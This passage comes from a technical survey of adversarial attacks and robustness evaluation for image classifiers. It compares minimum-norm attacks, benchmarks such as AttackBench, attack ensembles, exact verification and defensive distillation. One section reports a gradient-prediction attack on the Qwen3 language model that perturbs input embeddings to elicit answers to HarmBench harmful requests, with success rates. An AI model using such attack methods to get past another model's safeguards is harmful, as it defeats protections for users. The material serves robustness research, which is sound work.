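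This also explains why 100 steps can be enough. A typical CIFAR-10 perturbation has a length of about 0.15, and the radius can shrink from 1 to that length after 37 successes. Rony and colleagues chose 5% because 100 reductions take the radius to about 0.006, equivalent to changing a single pixel value by 1.5 grey levels. Rounding can reduce this to one level, the smallest change possible in an ordinary image file.

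The next table gives their results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The C&W budget is the number of values of c and the number of steps for each. In the median, a failed attack counts as a perturbation that turns the image uniformly grey. The table omits times for DeepFool because its implementation processed images one at a time without a graphics card.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Median L2 | Gradients per image | Seconds for 1,000 images |
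|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C&W, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.41 | 54,007 | 857 |
| MNIST | C&W, 1 × 100 | 99.4% | 1.64 | 100 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 2.29 | 98 | – |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.45 | 100 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 1.43 | 1,000 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W, 1 × 100 | 99.8% | 0.162 | 91 | 4.6 |
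| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.150 | 25 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.132 | 1,000 | 48 |
| ImageNet | C&W, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| ImageNet | C&W, 1 × 100 | 100% | 0.959 | 48 | 287 |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.323 | 100 | 594 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.319 | 1,000 | 5,934 |

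With 100 steps, DDN's median perturbation was 3% larger than that of the full C&W run on MNIST and smaller on the other two datasets. The full C&W run used 200 to 540 times as many gradients. Raising DDN from 100 to 1,000 steps reduced the median by only about 1% on these networks.

The short C&W runs are a fairer test of the algorithms because they had the same 100-step limit as the shortest DDN runs, although they averaged only 48 steps on ImageNet. Their median perturbations were 13% larger than DDN's on MNIST, 22% larger on CIFAR-10 and almost three times as large on ImageNet. Rony and colleagues also chose C&W's learning rate and c separately for each dataset from a grid of 35 settings, while DDN kept the same settings throughout.

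DeepFool had the smallest median perturbation on ImageNet, although its average was slightly larger than that of DDN with 1,000 steps. Its median may have been smaller than DDN's because DDN rounded its images at every step, which matters most in large photographs. DeepFool's many failures on MNIST may come from the black background, where clipping removes any change that would make a pixel darker.

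Targeted attacks gave similar results. For the hardest MNIST target, C&W with a single c and 100 steps succeeded on only 32% of images, while DDN with 100 steps succeeded on all of them. DDN's average distance was 2.60, close to the 2.54 of the full C&W run. On CIFAR-10, the full C&W run found slightly smaller perturbations than even DDN with 1,000 steps, averaging 0.391 against 0.405.

DDN's main weakness is its dependence on the gradient's direction. Rescaling makes a small gradient usable, but it can't recover a direction if the computer has rounded the gradient to zero. A poor direction can also make the attack fail at radii where adversarial examples exist, and DDN then increases the radius. On ImageNet, 0.4% of images were still classified correctly after 100 steps, but none were after 300.

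DDN's fewer gradient steps made it practical to train networks on nearly minimal perturbations. Rony and colleagues ran 100 DDN steps for every training image and capped the perturbation's length. Based on the number of gradients C&W used on MNIST, the same training with C&W would have needed about 540 times as many. Under the strongest result from C&W, DeepFool and DDN, their MNIST network classified 87% of images correctly when perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 1.5, compared with 67% for Mądry and colleagues' network. This comparison favours DDN, because Mądry and colleagues' network was trained to resist L∞ attacks.

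### FMN: the same rule for four distances

DDN's rule for the radius does not depend on L2 distance. To use it with another distance, an attack needs a way of fitting a perturbation into a given radius. Take the perturbation (0.6, −0.3, 0.1):

- For L2 distance, the attack scales every change by the same factor. A radius of 0.34 roughly halves the perturbation, giving (0.3, −0.15, 0.05).
- For L∞ distance, it clips each change. The same radius gives (0.34, −0.3, 0.1).
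- For L1 distance, it moves every change towards zero by the same amount. A radius of 0.5 gives (0.4, −0.1, 0).
- For L0 distance, it keeps only the largest changes. A radius of 1 gives (0.6, 0, 0).

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) works with all four distances. Like DDN, it replaces the search over c with a radius that adapts during a single run. The evaluator must still choose a step size and a loss.

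Shirian and colleagues compared the L1 version of FMN with APGD-L1, which searches within a fixed budget. With a budget of 4 on two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, FMN succeeded on 96.0% and 96.4% of images, and APGD-L1 on 96.0% and 96.9%. FMN succeeded less often than APGD-L1 on a CIFAR-100 network (92% against 97%), but more often on an ImageNet vision transformer with a budget of 20 (76% against 63.5%).

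FMN can therefore compete with an attack designed for a single budget, though neither is reliably stronger. These tests didn't include the C&W attack, so they don't show how much computation FMN saves compared with it.

### Walking along the boundary from a misclassified image

C&W, DDN and DeepFool all begin at the original image, where a confident network may give little useful gradient information. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, begin instead with an image that the network already misclassifies, however distant it is, and move along the decision boundary towards the original:

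1. Choose the starting image. In their experiments it was the closest image in the dataset to which the network gave a different label, or the target label in a targeted attack.
2. Find the boundary between this image and the original with up to ten steps of binary search.
3. Compute the gradient of the margin at the current image. It is perpendicular to the boundary there.
4. Find the step that brings the image closest to the original while landing on the linearised boundary, staying inside the box and not exceeding a maximum length. Take the step and return to step 3.

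The limit on the step length is called a trust region, because the linear approximation is reliable only near the current point. This limit is the attack's only hyperparameter. The boundary condition in step 4 replaces the penalty term, so there is no constant to balance misclassification against distance. Standard solvers for this small optimisation problem were too slow and numerically unstable, so Brendel and colleagues derived their own for L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distance. The boundary condition printed in the paper has the wrong sign. If the margin is m, the step must change it by −m, not m.

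In the two-pixel example, suppose the search starts from an image with a = 0 and b = 1. Binary search finds the boundary at (0, 0.65), a distance of 0.651 from the original image. A step based on the linearised boundary at that point reaches (0.28, 0.50), at a distance of 0.570, provided the trust region allows a step of 0.32. One more step reaches (0.31, 0.46), at a distance of 0.555, which is almost the minimum. From this start, the search benefits from the curvature that sent DeepFool in the wrong direction. A different start can lead to a different part of the boundary, where the search can end in a local minimum.

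Brendel and colleagues compared L2 attacks on six networks, using 1,000 images and the best of up to 96 hyperparameter settings for each existing attack. On an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks, the median distance was 1.15 for their attack, 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for C&W. The three medians were almost equal on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network (0.72, 0.73 and 0.75) and on a defensively distilled MNIST network (1.07, 1.07 and 1.09).

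The largest of these gains probably overstates the advantage over C&W. Rony and colleagues obtained a C&W median of 2.11 with the full 9 × 10,000 budget on what appears to be the same adversarially trained MNIST network. This is far below the 3.24 in the later comparison, which suggests that the C&W runs there were too short or badly tuned for this network. Even so, 1.15 is 45% smaller than 2.11.

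The two studies also disagree about DDN on ImageNet. DDN did better than C&W on Inception v3 in Rony and colleagues' tests, but worse on ResNet-50, another ordinary network, where Brendel and colleagues report 0.24 for DDN, 0.14 for C&W and 0.13 for their own attack. Differences in the networks, tuning and treatment of rounding may all contribute, and the results don't support a fixed ranking of DDN and C&W.

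For L2 distance, Brendel and colleagues found their attack significantly more query-efficient than C&W and at least as query-efficient as DDN. They also report that the extra optimisation in each step adds little to the running time. In later tests by Cinà and colleagues, however, the L0 version was far slower than σ-zero on ImageNet.

The boundary attack of Zhang and colleagues starts from the original image, quickly crosses the decision boundary, and then reduces its distance from the original image while staying near the boundary. They treat speed and distance as a trade-off, since an iterative attack can always look for a smaller perturbation if it has more time.

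### Adapting the penalty during a single run

Attacks can also keep the penalty form but avoid the repeated runs. An augmented Lagrangian method adds a multiplier λ and a squared penalty to the distance, then adjusts λ based on how far the current solution is from satisfying the constraint.

The one-dimensional example with a margin of 2 − 4δ shows how this works. Until the label changes, the method minimises

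δ² + λ·(2 − 4δ) + (ρ/2)·(2 − 4δ)²

After each minimisation, it raises λ by ρ times the remaining margin. With ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0 at the start, the solutions approach the true minimum of 0.5:

- The first solution is δ = 0.22, with a margin of 1.11, so λ becomes 0.11.
- The second is δ = 0.35, with a margin of 0.62, so λ becomes 0.17.
- The third is δ = 0.41, with a margin of 0.34, so λ becomes 0.21.

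The multiplier approaches 0.25, the smallest c at which the hinge penalty works in this example. A binary search finds such a value by trial and error, whereas the size of the remaining margin determines how much the multiplier changes.

In a network, each of these minimisations would be a long gradient search. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that standard versions of the method were therefore too slow to compete with other attacks. The paper's attack, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the multiplier together, without running an inner search to convergence. It smooths the multiplier with a moving average to limit the effect of sudden changes in the margin, and adapts its learning rate to the distance.

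ALMA's main advantage is that it works with any differentiable distance. Attacks such as DDN and FMN need a way to project onto the permitted region, which is difficult for perceptual measures. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* applies ALMA to L1 and L2 distance and to three perceptual measures: CIEDE2000, a formula for colour differences; SSIM, which compares image structure; and LPIPS, which compares a deep network's internal representations. The paper claims that ALMA combines the generality of penalty methods with the speed of attacks designed for one distance. The quality of the result still depends on how well the multiplier settles during the run, so an evaluator should check that the margin ends close to zero and that the best distance has stopped falling.

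Attacks that estimate multipliers are still used. Scionis and colleagues, for example, included the primal-dual attack in the ensembles they built in 2026. They allowed each attack at most 1,000 queries, or about 500 gradient steps. Their selection procedure gave some attacks only 100 to 200 queries, because further optimisation rarely improved the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's comparison runs used 400,000 queries, more than a thousand times as many.

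### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

All these methods reduce the number of gradients computed. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, reduce the computation needed for each gradient by avoiding the backward pass. They fit a linear regression that predicts the input gradient from the activations in an intermediate layer. The attack runs a partial forward pass to get these activations, uses the regression to predict the gradient, and takes one step of fixed size in the direction of the predicted gradient's sign.

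They tested the method on language models, where the attack changes the numerical vectors that represent the input text. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the attack's success rate on prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 12.6% with exact gradients to 6.8% with predicted ones. But using predicted gradients let the attack produce about 60 perturbed inputs per second instead of 5, so the number of successful attacks per second rose by 532%. The regression must be retrained for each model and each type of prompt.

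The method does not seek minimal perturbations, and its errors in predicting gradients would seriously hinder an attack that does. Going from two steps to ten raised the success rate on Qwen3 from 16.5% to 35.6% with exact gradients, but lowered it from 6.5% to 3.9% with predicted gradients. A minimum-norm search depends on many small corrections near the decision boundary, where these results suggest predicted gradients would be least useful.

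## Measuring perturbation size against computing cost

A fair comparison gives every attack the same images, networks and amount of computation. One step of one attack can take more computation than one step of another, so in *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues count queries instead of steps. An ordinary gradient step uses two queries, one forward pass and one backward pass. A step that computes the gradients of two logits separately uses three, and restarts or searches for a penalty constant multiply the total.

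AttackBench wraps the network in code that counts the queries for each image. After 2,000 queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can make no more progress. The wrapper also saves the adversarial example from the run that is closest to the original image, because some attacks return their last image even when an earlier one was closer.

Fixed-budget attacks need an outer search over perturbation budgets to be included in the comparison. For L2 distance, the search starts with a budget of 1, halves it after a success and doubles it after a failure. Once it has found one budget that works and one that doesn't, it continues by binary search. The search runs the attack ten times in total, and the 2,000 queries are shared across those runs.

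### Robustness curves

Suppose two attacks, A and B, give the following distances for five images. The network already misclassifies image 1, so its distance is 0.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | failed | 0.9 |

The robustness curve for attack A starts at 80%, the network's accuracy on unchanged images. It drops to 60% at a perturbation size of 0.2, to 40% at 0.5, to 20% at 0.6 and to zero at 0.9. The area under the curve is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.44, which is also the average of the five distances. A stronger attack gives a lower curve and a smaller area.

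The curve for attack B never reaches zero, because B fails on image 5. Two common summaries, the average and the median distance, do not show this failure. Over the images that each attack had to change and did, the average is 0.55 for A and 0.47 for B. The median over all five images is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. B looks better on both, although it beats A on only one image. The area under the curve up to a size of 0.9 counts the failure as a distance of 0.9, so it is slightly smaller for A (0.44) than for B (0.46).

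### The AttackBench index

Areas from different networks are not comparable, since a robust network gives a large area under any attack. Cinà and colleagues therefore compare each attack with a frontier, the curve that results from keeping the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. The last column of the table above is the frontier for A and B. With a for the accuracy on unchanged images and ε₀ for the size at which the frontier reaches zero, the index is

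(a·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a·ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Both areas run from 0 to ε₀. If a is 0.9, ε₀ is 1, and the areas are 0.45 for the attack and 0.40 for the frontier, the index is (0.9 − 0.45) / (0.9 − 0.40) = 0.9. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. The printed formula uses the accuracy at ε₀ in place of a, but that accuracy is zero for the frontier, and the accompanying text makes clear that it should be a.

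In this example, an index of 0.9 corresponds to perturbations that are 12.5% larger on average. This relation varies because the most robust image alone determines ε₀. If most images were easy to attack and the frontier's area were only 0.10, an attack with an area of 0.20 would need perturbations twice as large on average but would score 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. An attack can therefore score close to 1 even if its perturbations on the easier images are proportionally much larger than the frontier's.

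### Which attacks came closest to the frontier

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations from six software libraries and from the attacks' own authors. All the attacks were untargeted and ran with default settings, except that most versions of C&W needed fewer steps to fit the query limit. They attacked five CIFAR-10 networks, using the full test set, and four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its counts for the two datasets add up to 650.

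The table gives the L2 index, in per cent, for one implementation of each attack on the five CIFAR-10 networks. APGD is projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | Obscured gradients | Adversarial training | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
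| C&W | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

C&W is within a few points of the best attacks on the undefended and the adversarially trained network, even when limited to 2,000 queries. ALMA has the highest scores in the table on both but does badly on two other networks, so its mean is far below DDN's. FAB changed the label of 98% of images on the network with obscured gradients but scored only 1.2%, because its perturbations were so large. A success rate with no limit on perturbation size is therefore almost useless as a measure of an attack's strength. FAB and DeepFool both use a linear approximation to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, and this network's gradients probably made that estimate wrong.

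For L0 distance, σ-zero was clearly the best attack, with a mean index of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. For L∞, the best was a version of APGD that targets several classes in turn, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. For L1, a primal-dual attack called PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2%, and APGD led on ImageNet with 98%. No attack reached 100% for any distance, so each sometimes missed a closer adversarial example that another attack found.

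Nearly all the top attacks rescale or project the gradient so that its length does not determine the step, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Few of them use Adam or momentum. The attacks also differ in many other ways, and Cinà and colleagues did not test each feature separately.

The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of running time. DDN and APGD have the same mean L2 index on CIFAR-10, but DDN took 278 seconds for about 2,000 queries, while APGD took 709 seconds for about 1,530. The APGD figures come from its original code, which was much slower than the version in the AdvLib library.

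### The same attack in different libraries

The largest differences in AttackBench are often between two versions of one attack:

- For L1 distance on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and 26% in the ART library. ART starts each run from five random points instead of one, so the queries ran out before the outer search could try smaller budgets.
- On ImageNet, the AdvLib version of APGD scored 95.9% for L2 and 97% for L∞, against 36.2% and 39.1% for the original. The original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio, a logit margin divided by another gap between logits.
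- On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the C&W L2 attack scored between 95.5% in CleverHans and 68.8% in ART. ART computes the gradients of two logits in separate backward passes, which leaves fewer steps within the limit.

These results rank implementations with particular settings, so a low rank doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm is weak. The attack of Brendel and colleagues, which starts from a misclassified image, was among the worst in AttackBench for L1, L2 and L∞ distance. On the undefended network, its L2 version in the Foolbox library typically made over 600 forward passes and no backward passes, so it seems never to have found a starting image. But under L∞ distance on the network with confidence-calibrated training, the attack succeeded on 92% of images and scored 90.7%.

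Some entries in the published tables also do not fit the formula. In the L2 test on the undefended network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass, and succeeded on 5.2% of images. It can only have counted images the network already misclassified, so its index should be zero, but the table lists 66.2%. Anyone relying on a single score should check it against the success rate and the number of queries.

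### Dividing queries among several attacks

Since no single attack reaches the frontier, an evaluator can run several and keep the smallest distance for each image. The question is then how many queries each attack should get. Scionis and colleagues answer it in *Adversarial Frontiers* with a greedy algorithm that uses the AttackBench index, averaged over a set of networks:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
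2. List every permitted increase, which raises one attack to a higher level between 100 and 1,000 queries, in steps of 100.
3. For each increase, compute how much the ensemble's index would rise and divide this by the number of added queries.
4. Apply the increase with the highest ratio and repeat from step 2. Stop when the total budget leaves no room for another increase or no increase improves the index.

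For example, if 100 more queries for one attack would raise the index by 0.01 and 400 more for another would raise it by 0.02, the algorithm chooses the first, which gains twice as much per query. An attack with a poor average can still enter the ensemble if it does well on images where the other attacks do poorly.

The pool also contains variants of each attack, which are runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most attacks, five random restarts. An attack with all its variants can use 15,000 queries per image. The algorithm can add restarts only after the basic run, and it can't give a run aimed at a less likely class more queries than one aimed at a more likely class. Because Scionis and colleagues recorded the distances every 10 queries in one full run of the pool, the algorithm can evaluate every allocation without running the attacks again.

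They chose the allocations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others (eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet), with 1,000 images each. The mean index on those 13 was within 0.4 points of the mean on the first 17 for every distance and budget, so the allocations did not depend much on the particular networks.

### Comparison with AutoAttack

The usual benchmark for these ensembles is AutoAttack, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses to rank defences. It combines four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio, FAB, and Square, a random search that uses only the network's outputs. AutoAttack tests one perturbation size at a time and has no version for L0 distance. The table gives the mean index on the 13 held-out networks and, in brackets, the number of networks on which the ensemble matched or exceeded AutoAttack.

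| Distance | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | – | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% (8) | 98.6% (12) | 98.9% (13) |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% (12) | 99.4% (12) | 99.6% (12) |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% (9) | 99.5% (10) | 99.6% (10) |

Each additional 4,000 queries improves the index by less than the previous 4,000. For L2 distance, the index rises by 0.53 points between 4,000 and 8,000 queries and by 0.20 points between 8,000 and 12,000. The gains are 0.78 and 0.33 for L1, and 0.18 and 0.10 for L∞. The way the queries were allocated helps to explain this. Of the 8,000 queries added to the L1 ensemble after the first 4,000, 7,800 went to restarts of attacks already in it. A restart helps only on images where a new starting point leads to a closer adversarial example.

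The comparison with AutoAttack is approximate, because Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes per network and joined the results with straight lines. Where accuracy falls quickly and then levels off, these lines lie above the true curve and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. This could affect the L1 and L∞ results, where the differences are often a few tenths of a point.

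At the single perturbation sizes that AutoAttack normally tests, the result depends strongly on the distance measure. The L2 ensembles reduced accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack on all 13 networks, even with 4,000 queries, and with 12,000 they reduced it by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. The L1 ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on two networks with 4,000 queries and on ten with 12,000. For L∞, the largest ensemble matched AutoAttack on only five networks, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more.

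AutoAttack can also need much less computation when one perturbation size is enough. It stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so it needs few queries against a weak defence. It averaged 192 queries per image on one network that it reduced to 0% accuracy under L∞ distance, and needed about 7,000 on the most robust held-out networks. The ensembles are better for a complete curve, since AutoAttack has to run again for every point on it.

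### Rankings that depend on the chosen size

The ranking of two defences can change with the permitted perturbation size, because their accuracy curves can cross. Under the largest attack ensemble at an L2 size of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks classified 70.3% of images correctly, compared with 58.9% for one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. At larger sizes the second network does better, and the area under its whole curve is slightly larger.

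When Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2 distance, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under L∞. Some of this movement matters little in practice, because at very large sizes most networks are close to 0% accuracy and a few images can change a network's rank by several places.

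Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing an arbitrary perturbation size. They divide the area under each defence's curve by the area under a defence frontier, which is built from the largest distance that any defence achieved for each image. This ratio gives equal weight to all sizes, including those at which anyone would notice the change. An evaluator who knows which sizes matter in an application should compare the curves at those sizes.

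The ensembles also let an evaluator decide early between an established defence and a new one. Suppose the established defence has a full curve from 12,000 queries, and the new defence's curve is already below it after 4,000. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve, so Scionis and colleagues conclude that the evaluator can reject the new defence. This holds if the established defence's curve is accurate. But that curve is also an upper estimate, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new defence's curve.

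### Adversarial examples that the whole pool misses

The AttackBench index compares attacks only with one another. In the worked example, the frontier had an area of 0.40. If the true minimum distances gave an area of 0.30, an attack that matched the frontier would score 1, although its index against the true minimum would be 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. Adding a better attack to the pool would lower the scores of all the others, even if their results stayed the same.

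A large pool helps only if its attacks fail on different images. All the attacks in both benchmarks use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. Even on an ordinary network, several attacks can follow similar gradients into the same local minimum. An index of 99.6% is therefore strong evidence that the other attacks in the pool would add little, but it doesn't limit how far the smallest possible perturbation could be below the frontier.

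### Why exact minima are hard to compute

Finding the true minimum requires a method that can rule out every closer adversarial example. Most work on this concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for an input z. A unit is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. Inputs that activate the same units form a region where the whole network is linear, and a solver can find the smallest adversarial perturbation within that region. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) points out that solving this problem for every region and keeping the smallest result would give the exact minimum. But a network with 72 ReLU units can have up to 2⁷² (about 5 × 10²¹) patterns of active units, so the paper's attack searches a random selection of regions.

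No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given L∞ distance is NP-complete. A proposed example can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but an efficient method for finding one would also efficiently solve every other problem in NP. The paper also extends the result to other Lp distances and to targeted attacks.

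The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into an attack on a network. A 3SAT formula consists of m clauses, such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. One simple version of the translation works as follows:

1. Use one pixel per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Set every pixel of the original image to 0.5 and allow an L∞ distance of 0.5, so that every combination of 0s and 1s is within reach.
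2. Compute each clause with a ReLU unit. For "a or not b or c", 1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't.
3. For each pixel, compute a − ReLU(2a − 1). This is 0 if the pixel is exactly 0 or 1, and positive for values in between.
4. Add up the clauses, subtract the results of step 3, and change the label only if the total reaches m.

The total can reach m only if every pixel is 0 or 1 and every clause holds, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast exact attack would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

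This result concerns the hardest networks, which may differ greatly from trained ones. Marro and Lombardi state that they chose their networks without considering how likely they are to arise. But small networks can also be hard. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, show that the closely related problem of whether a network can produce a specified output is already NP-hard with one layer. They also note that guessing real numbers doesn't help without a limit on how many digits they need. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) gives such a limit, which an earlier proof had lacked. Marro and Lombardi avoid the problem by assuming inputs of fixed precision, as in an ordinary image file.

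### How exact solvers work

*Reluplex* (2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLU units directly. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general logic solver may try both states of every unit, while Reluplex delays splitting a unit into its two cases for as long as possible. Reluplex often has to check far fewer cases, but the number can still grow exponentially.

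*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) instead writes the minimum-norm problem as an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a unit's input z lies between −2 and 3, a variable s that is 0 or 1 can represent its state, and the unit's output v must satisfy

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ 3s, v ≤ z + 2(1 − s)

These conditions force v = z when s = 1 and v = 0 when s = 0. The solver searches over the values of s and discards groups of them when it can prove they contain no solution closer than the best so far. Croce and Hein nevertheless describe the computation as prohibitive for large networks with ordinary training.

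### How far attacks are from the true minimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to check the C&W attack under L1 as well as L∞ distance, both on their small MNIST network and on an adversarially trained copy of it:

| Network and distance | Searches finished | C&W average | True minimum, average | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
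| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six finished searches are too few to support the 34.9% figure. The L1 searches were slower partly because Reluplex needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to represent the absolute change. Carlini and colleagues could not explain why the adversarially trained network was easier to analyse. They had suspected that its ReLUs changed state less often between the original and the adversarial image, but found no significant difference.

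When the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for other targets too. For one image of a 9, the true minimum perturbations were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. For most targets, gradient descent had started by moving away from the closest adversarial example. Taking random steps before the descent did not help significantly, but a small step towards the true minimum was enough for the attack to find it. This is direct evidence that restarts and extra target classes, which use many of the 2026 ensembles' queries, can all miss the same adversarial example.

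An attack that overestimates the minimum perturbation by a similar proportion on two networks can still compare them well. In the 35 L∞ searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average C&W distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Carlini and colleagues also call the rise in the true minimum a 423% improvement, but a factor of 4.2 is an increase of about 320%. Adversarial training reduced the true minimum in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average.

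Later evidence suggests that a pool of attacks comes closer to the exact minimum distance than a single attack does. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and found that the best result overestimated the exact distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. The best result also predicted the exact distance closely, with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The networks and solvers differed from those of Carlini and colleagues, so the smaller gap isn't due to the pool alone. Both studies report averages over networks small enough to solve exactly, so the gap may be larger on bigger networks or for particular images.

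### Certified lower bounds

For larger networks, a verifier can prove a lower bound instead of finding the exact minimum. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the same choice in current methods, which either approximate or use more computation to get a complete answer. One way to approximate is to let s in the conditions above take any value between 0 and 1. A linear solver can then handle the problem quickly, but the approximate network allows outputs that the real one can't produce. For an input of z = 0, the real unit outputs 0, while s = 0.4 allows any output up to 1.2. If the approximate network keeps the correct label throughout a given distance, the real network must keep it too.

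The extra flexibility makes the certified distance smaller than the true minimum, and the error can build up from layer to layer. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) therefore compares verifiers by the size of their certified bounds, where a larger bound means a tighter method. Attacks are better when they find smaller distances. The remaining gap between the distance an attack finds and the distance a verifier certifies can come from a weak attack, a loose proof or both.

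Unlike a proven lower bound, an estimated one can be larger than the smallest perturbation that fools the network. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) reports that one such estimate, which works on large networks, often exceeded a known upper bound. For example, an estimate of 0.08 is wrong if an attack has already succeeded with a perturbation of 0.05.

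## Defensive distillation: the training procedure and the first evidence for it

The first evidence for defensive distillation overstated its benefit because it came from attacks that work badly on distilled networks. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed the method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) and reported that it cut an attack's success rate from about 96% to under 0.5%.

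*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes ordinary distillation, which trains a small network on the class probabilities of a larger one so that the small network performs almost as well but needs less computation to run. In the paper's MNIST test, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation from a larger network that made 67.

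### The four steps

Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same shape, because its purpose is robustness and not compression:

1. Choose a temperature T above 1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, dividing its logits by T before the softmax.
2. Run this network on every training image, still at temperature T, and record the probabilities. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the same images at temperature T, using the soft labels in place of the ordinary ones.
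4. Set the temperature of the second network back to 1 and use it to classify new images.

The defender has to train two networks, but classifying an image takes no longer than before. The method needs no change to the architecture and no adversarial examples during training.

### What temperature does to the probabilities

With temperature, the softmax becomes

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ/T)

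The table shows the probabilities for logits of 10, 6 and 2.

| T | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.606 | 0.272 | 0.122 |
| 20 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.333 | 0.320 |

As T rises, the probabilities approach one third each, but their order stays the same. The label therefore doesn't depend on the temperature.

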